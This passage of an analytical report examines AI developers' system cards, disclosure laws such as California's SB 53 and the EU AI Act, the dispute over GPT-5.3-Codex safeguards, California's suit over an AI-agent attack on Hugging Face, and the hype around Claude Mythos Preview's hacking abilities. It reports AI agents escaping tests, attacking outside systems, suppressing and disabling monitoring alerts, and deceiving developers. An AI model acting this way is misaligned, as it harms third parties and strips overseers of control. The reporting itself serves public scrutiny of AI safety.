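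Above some modest length, though, the page count is little help in judging candour. A developer can add pages of coding benchmarks, charts or discussion of the model's welfare without admitting anything. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, contrasts Anthropic's 212-page card with the far fewer words from OpenAI. But Anthropic's card couldn't include the most serious thing an early version of Opus 4.6 had done, a break-in in January, because Anthropic didn't yet know about it.

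Long cards also take a long time to read. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. They report an average of 30,700 words per system card. That can't be the average for all 22 documents, because they would then total 675,000 words. It presumably covers only the longer documents, of which there can be at most 15. A customer comparing two cards of that length would need more than four hours to read them, and might reasonably prefer two good summaries.

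### What SB 53 requires in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). With that definition in law, OpenAI could no longer exempt a model simply by calling it "not a frontier model". But readers often can't check whether a model exceeds the threshold, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used.

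The statute requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A card that arrives six weeks later, like Grok 4's, would be too late. The statute makes an exception for a model that the developer makes available mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. A company might claim that exception for a preview, but the claim would be hard to defend if anyone could sign up.

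The report can be part of a system card. It must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

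The statute's list of what the report must contain mentions neither capabilities nor limitations, although National Law Review describes the report as a summary of the model's "capabilities, limitations, and the results of safety assessments". A developer whose model often gets drug doses wrong would not have to say so in the report. The law also doesn't prescribe how to express uncertainty, so a developer could report a catastrophic risk as "low" without giving a range of probabilities or saying what it had not tested.

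SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that these summaries are confidential. The break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so the public may never see assessments of that kind of risk through SB 53.

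Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Whether an attack on another company's computers that injures nobody counts may therefore depend on whether the model deceived its developer.

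Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to the remedy that The AI Research Center proposed for telling a withheld result from a missing test. But it leaves a large gap, because the law requires only summaries, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything.

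SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

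### The EU and New York

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's.

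| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| For the public | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summary of training content; under the Code, shortened safety documents where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Safety framework and reports, much as in California |
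| For the regulator | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Full safety framework, model report and incident reports | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The AI Act requires a developer to give firms that build on its model enough information for a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". That information would help the firm selling summaries of discharge letters, but the developer doesn't have to share it with the doctors who use the summaries.

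The Code requires far more reporting on uncertainty than SB 53 does. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margin they allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their argument. The report must also describe how testers brought out the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

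These requirements closely match the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in all three 2025 reports. Officials in Brussels may now be able to read the missing details, but the public gets at most a shortened version. The developer can remove anything from that version that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The EU can fine a developer for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. The word "incomplete" covers omissions, which a ban on false statements may not. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered omissions. It forbade knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the required documents.

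### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber abilities, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

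The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following its own framework, which SB 53 makes binding. Under the framework, a model with High cyber abilities needs special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI seemed not to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, describes training the model to refuse malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Those measures protect against harmful users but would do little about a model that misbehaves on its own.

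OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

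Critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it was using tests it knew to be incomplete to rule out that ability and decide that a safeguard was unnecessary.

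The second criticism seems stronger. Whether the wording was ambiguous is a question for lawyers, but OpenAI could easily have removed the doubt before the release, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made a similar point, saying that the law requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about following it.

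The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. No public finding on the allegation seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026, so the public doesn't know whether officials rejected it, are still considering it or never took it up.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older and broader than SB 53. Neither CBS News nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

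The suit is mainly about unsafe testing, but it also concerns OpenAI's promises about safety and security, which Attorney General Rob Bonta calls deceptive. According to CBS News, he alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. He also says the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

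Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. It also said the suit singled the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

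### Whether liability makes developers more candid

A developer's lawyers could read the California suit as a reason to disclose less, because a company's own warnings are good evidence of what it knew. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". According to the Associated Press, Bonta pointed to OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

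Vague wording is also hard to prove false. If a card gives the chance of serious harm as below 1% a year, a court can ask what supported that figure. Calling the chance "low" without defining it is much safer for the company. A ban on misleading statements could therefore lead lawyers to replace figures with adjectives and delete whatever the law doesn't require.

The opposing argument is that an honest statement of doubt is about the safest thing a developer can write. If a card states that "our tests cannot show whether the model has this ability", it is hard to call that a false reassurance if the ability turns up later. A firm claim that the model lacks the ability is much riskier. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also gives developers a reason to keep records of the evidence behind each claim. And because the law protects employees who report serious risks,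 a company can't count on keeping its doubts private.

Company reports offer some evidence on this. A 1995 US law gives firms that make forecasts some protection from shareholders' lawsuits if they add "meaningful cautionary statements", and courts have refused to accept boilerplate. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that when such warnings were voluntary, firms at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more often and wrote more readably, which is the opposite of defensive vagueness. Once regulators made the warnings compulsory, the other firms largely caught up.

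The comparison with AI is imperfect because shareholders can sue a company for very large sums, whereas the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. General laws against deception are probably the bigger threat. For instance, Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. However, that suit is about harm to ChatGPT's users and isn't known to rely on a system card.

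The securities law also gives legal protection to specific warnings, and SB 53 has nothing quite like that. SB 53 penalises misleading statements and protects reasonable ones, but a developer that says almost nothing about its doubts faces little risk under either rule. A legislature that wanted candour would probably have to require particular statements, such as what the developer left untested and what result would change its mind, and then protect developers who answer honestly. The EU's Code already has similar provisions, but they mostly apply to documents that the public will not see.

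## Whether the cards are marketing

Developers sell the models their cards describe, so they have a commercial interest in what readers conclude. Critics who call the cards marketing make at least three separate charges.

The most common charge is that developers present their results too favourably. Stein-Perlman made it in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, and Simula accused Anthropic of reporting regressions beneath a reassuring headline. Other critics say that developers advertise a model's power by warning about its dangers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that many of the industry's most vocal critics would agree on this with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time. These critics consider the warnings self-serving because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. Some critics, mostly bloggers,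 also complain that a very long card makes a developer look responsible without informing anyone.

A developer can play down a model's risks and play up its dangers in the same card. Customers want a model that is powerful and does what they ask, so frightening abilities and excellent behaviour both help to sell it. Critics accused Anthropic of advertising both with Claude Mythos Preview.

### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

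On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release this model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix important software first, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

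The security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's Claude Mythos announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked, and complained in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026) that reporters were repeating the company's points uncritically. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus felt that the public had been played "to a certain degree". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he argued that Anthropic had tested the model with important protections switched off, that free models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than earlier ones.

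Two months later, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement and that the company had since added some guardrails and released the model. The jump suggests that the alarm didn't hurt Anthropic with investors, but it doesn't show that Anthropic raised the alarm to increase its valuation. The release is weaker evidence than Marcus implies, because the public version, Fable 5, had extra safeguards and Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

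If the warnings are advertising, they probably work better on investors and corporate customers than on the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but he blamed this more on a general loss of trust in companies and governments than on warnings from people like himself.

Schneier wrote that the new models could turn flaws into working attacks without human help, and that people who were panicking were right about the problem, if not necessarily about its timing. He never said that Anthropic had invented the danger. A company can publicise a real danger because the publicity is useful, so its motives are weak evidence about whether the warning is true.

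Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a more useful criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she notes that Anthropic gave no false positive rate and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She adds that withholding the model made it harder for independent experts to check the claims. Ajder, another commentator in the article, thought the claims "appear to be substantial".

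Readers had to take the headline number largely on trust. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and that Anthropic had not said how many it had validated. Anthropic had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, which attackers could have used, but it could have published the share that human reviewers confirmed. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, cites a report that people had reviewed only 198 of the findings. That is enough to estimate the share of real flaws to within about 7 percentage points, if the reviewers chose the 198 at random.

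### Whether partners would have exposed a false claim

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's word, citing the flaws that the company had already demonstrated and the cooperation of the world's biggest technology and security firms. If the claims were false, he wrote, "the whole thing would quickly and obviously backfire".

This is a strong argument against outright invention, because the partners could run the model on their own code and would soon have noticed if it found nothing. It is a weaker argument against exaggeration, because a partner that found 20 real flaws had no particular reason to dispute the word "thousands". Partners also benefited from the arrangement, as Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Ingram in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*. In the first week, flyingpenguin observed that the partners' published endorsements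 didn't name any specific flaw, though a week was rather early to expect one.

Outsiders later reported findings. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a list of links on gwern.net, includes accounts from Cloudflare and the security company XBOW. It also lists an article on using the model to secure Firefox, with a note that there were more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. These accounts support Mowshowitz's view that the ability was real.

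Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was much less impressed. The model found a vulnerability in curl, but Stenberg, posting as bagder, concluded in *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability* that the hype "was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He and the Firefox developers could both be right, since a tool will find less in code that other tools have already searched thoroughly. Stenberg's post is the kind of public contradiction that Mowshowitz's argument relies on, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have suffered much from it, which suggests that exaggerated claims are much safer for a company than false ones.

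Critics also cite Aisle, a security company that used older and cheaper models to find some of the software flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to flyingpenguin, all eight models that Aisle tried detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A commenter on Schneier's post objected that Aisle had told the models where to look, and that the models often reported flaws in code that was already fixed.

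If the comment is right, we can learn little from Aisle's result about searching a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Somebody would then have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find the one real flaw. But nobody outside Anthropic could do the same calculation for Mythos Preview, because the company hadn't published that model's false-positive rate either.

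### How two bugs became 181 exploits

The most widely repeated figure came from a test of whether the model could turn Firefox crashes into working attacks. Anthropic ran the model five times on each of 50 types of crash, and it succeeded in 181 of the 250 runs, or 72.4%. But flyingpenguin points to the card's next chart, in which the rate falls to 4.4% once Anthropic removes the two easiest bugs. Anthropic wrote that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs".

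The runs that started from those two bugs account for at most 10 successes. In most of the others, the model must have turned to one of the same two bugs, so 181 is the number of successful runs, and the model exploited far fewer different bugs. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the crashes. Yet Schneier on Security credits Mythos Preview with finding the flaws and turning them into "181 usable attacks".

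That error matters for the charge that the alarm is advertising, because the card contained all the corrections to it. The card also reported two failures that flyingpenguin considers the real assessment of the threat: the model could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new exploits in a properly configured and patched sandbox. The card was much more sober than the publicity around it. The claim of "thousands" of flaws came from Anthropic's announcement, and the card's chapter on cyber abilities contains no such count.

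The blog goes too far when it concludes that Mythos Preview barely differs from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models recognised the same two bugs, but only Mythos Preview could turn them into attacks, which is the step that causes harm.

### What the British test supports

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating safety evaluations like other experiments, by asking what the tester measured and which claims the result supports. These questions apply to the best-known outside test of Mythos Preview, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had the model attempt a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

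AISI doesn't sell the model, and it tested whether the model could complete a long attack. The result therefore supports Anthropic's claim that the model could do more than spot flaws, and makes it hard to argue that the danger was only publicity. The success rate is very uncertain because there were only ten attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The result may also explain why informed people disagreed about whether the model was a leap. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that it scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called this "solid incremental progress". If every step of an attack has the same chance s of success, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 32 is

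s³².

A model that succeeds at 93% of steps completes the attack about 10% of the time. At 96.3% it completes the attack about 30% of the time, and at 98% about 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and these rates are only illustrative, but they show how a small gain in skill can make an attack much more likely to succeed.

AISI's result doesn't test several of Anthropic's claims. It provides no evidence about the number of flaws in real software, about attacks on a company whose staff notice and respond, or about Anthropic's other big claim, that the model behaved unusually well. It also can't show that withholding the model was the right decision.

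### "Best-aligned" and other favourable readings

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, said that Anthropic could truthfully have claimed only "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks". He compared the model to a clever candidate for the civil service in imperial China, who would have written excellent essays on Confucian ethics whatever he believed. Nate Soares, of the same institute, accused Anthropic of training away the visible signs of trouble and then praising the result.

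Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the card was fairly clear that its methods would not be good enough for a superintelligent system. But he said that his first drafts had been blunter, and that with more time he would have pushed for somewhat different language. He didn't say who had changed the drafts or why. Soares appreciated the blunt passages but thought the repeated praise gave a different impression. Mowshowitz said he was closer to Soares's view than Thomas was, though he found Soares too demanding.

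Thomas's reply is valuable because outsiders almost never learn that a card became softer between draft and publication. But the reply doesn't show that a marketing department was responsible, since lack of time would have the same effect.

Anthropic also narrowed some of its reassurances. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report that accompanied the card, includes a changelog dated three days after publication. The changelog clarifies that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The mistake had made the company look better, but a company interested only in publicity could have left it uncorrected.

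The dispute over the newest card, from November 2026, is about Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, the one for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz discusses this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and he thought the company could not confidently deny the acceleration after that.

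He has a point, but the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. He says METR's estimate refers to a different internal model, though one he considers reasonably close in ability. Progress can also speed up because a company buys more computers or hires more people. To make its conclusion convincing, Anthropic would need to show how much of the increase came from those sources.

### Length as a sign of responsibility

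Flyingpenguin complains that only seven of the 244 pages in the Mythos Preview card deal with cyber abilities, which Anthropic gave as its reason for withholding the model. Most of the rest covers alignment, the model's welfare, general benchmarks and impressions of the model. Those subjects matter to some readers, but anyone checking the alarming claim about cyber abilities had to find those seven pages.

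Samadi makes a milder version of this criticism and argues that showing publicly and more clearly how evidence supports claims would improve practice more than writing longer reports.

Still, length is some evidence of effort, since a long card used to take many people weeks of work. In October 2026, Amodei listed Anthropic's extensive reports and cards, and the delay of Mythos, among decisions that showed its commitment to safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these had been costly, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Amodei said that people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision. Length will become weaker evidence as AI models do more of the writing, because a developer will be able to produce 300 pages with little more effort than 30.

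### Why cards may get worse

Automated writing could lower the quality of cards if a model writes just well enough that busy staff stop checking its work. This decline would be easy to miss, whereas nobody would rely on obviously bad cards. Developers may also run more of their tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the released one. This already happens with outside testers. METR received an early version related to Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

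Checking the cards will probably get harder too. If models improve faster, critics will have less time to study a card before the dangers it describes could occur. Companies will guard their research methods more closely, so more of the argument will rest on evidence the public can't see, as much of METR's November assessment did.

But the strongest reason for pessimism is that a developer's incentive to understate risk grows with the risk. A developer whose models pose little risk loses nothing by reporting this honestly. If the risk becomes high, an honest card might lead a government to stop the release, alarm other countries or drive away the company's own staff. The developer would then have far more to gain from calling the risk low, and the claim would be further from the truth. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that expects to win or lose the whole race within a year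 will be very reluctant to stop for three months.

Other forces could improve the cards. AI models can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can. Developers may put more effort into the cards as more depends on them, and governments, rivals and independent researchers will have better reasons to check them. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, which gives it more reason to impress investors but also exposes it to securities law if it misleads them.

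The pessimistic case seems somewhat stronger, mainly because nothing has properly tested the incentives so far. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, it chose candour even though this somewhat hurt its image, but a "low" rating didn't require it to withdraw anything. A better test would be a card in which a developer calls a risk "high" and therefore can't sell the model.

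Outside criticism can help, partly because it reaches the people who write the cards. Company staff may sincerely believe on flimsy evidence that a model is safe, and a critic who finds the invalid step in their argument may change their minds before a release.

Criticism can also backfire if companies get more abuse for publishing a weak card than for publishing none. After Anthropic described troubling behaviour by its Claude 4 models in 2025, many readers treated it as something the company had designed and endorsed, according to *Claude 4 You*, a review of that release. They missed that Anthropic had looked for the behaviour and that other companies' models do similar things.

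Critics can reduce this danger by asking every developer the same question. For example, when Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in its filters for biological weapons, critics could have objected to the gap and also asked OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI whether they had searched their own records for one. A company that refused to answer would then have looked worse than Anthropic.

### Anthropic on the weakness of safety tests

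Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests of whether a model causes or contributes to harm. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that good evaluations are hard to build.

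This comes close to Yudkowsky's complaint about "best-aligned", and it applies to many sentences in Anthropic's own cards. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan describes several of the weaknesses the company lists. Results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or just reorder the answers. A single-message test can miss a user who gradually extracts dangerous information over five messages. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people in crisis who need support.

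Anthropic recommends that developers define what they want to measure before testing, check automated graders against human experts, and report statistical uncertainty. Its September card does not meet the last of these standards where it gives rates of bad behaviour without totals.

In 2023, Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* already called many existing tests limited indicators of a model's abilities or safety. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly concedes that the company relies on proxies because nobody can put a model in every possible situation. In one study, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though it had some reason to expect the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models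 even though they didn't match how often the models respected warnings in real use.

A cynic could call these posts marketing too, since admitting general weaknesses makes a company look thoughtful and does it little harm. The warnings would be more useful if they also appeared in the cards, next to the results they affect.

### Telling disclosure from advertising

Readers can check whether a developer gives unfavourable results as much prominence as favourable ones, even though they can't observe its motives. Which results are unfavourable depends on what the developer might be selling. If Anthropic was advertising a model that was dangerously good at hacking, the 181 successful runs were favourable, and the 4.4% and the failed attack on the industrial system were unfavourable. If it was advertising a well-behaved assistant, the unfavourable results were the ones about misbehaviour. The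 card included both kinds of unfavourable result. The publicity repeated the 181, but a candid announcement would have given the 4.4% immediately after it.

Advertising also tends to rely on claims that nobody else can check. Anyone with the skill can examine a flaw in OpenBSD that its developers have since fixed, but in April nobody outside Anthropic could count the thousands of flaws it said were waiting. Sometimes outsiders need access to find out how much evidence supports a claim. When METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the work of its entry-level researchers, it found that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That is thin evidence, but readers who know the number can discount the conclusion.

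A developer that is trying to inform people should also be willing to make predictions that could fail. "Too dangerous to release" is hard to disprove once the developer restricts the model. If nothing terrible happens, the restriction may have worked or the danger may never have existed, so Marcus's remark that the world hadn't ended two months later proves little. Anthropic could instead have predicted what share of its reports of software flaws the maintainers would confirm, or how soon a freely available model would complete AISI's simulated attack.

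The same approach would help with the thresholds. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.2, no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold. But he wanted to know what score would have put it over. Reed and colleagues had asked developers to state much the same thing before testing.
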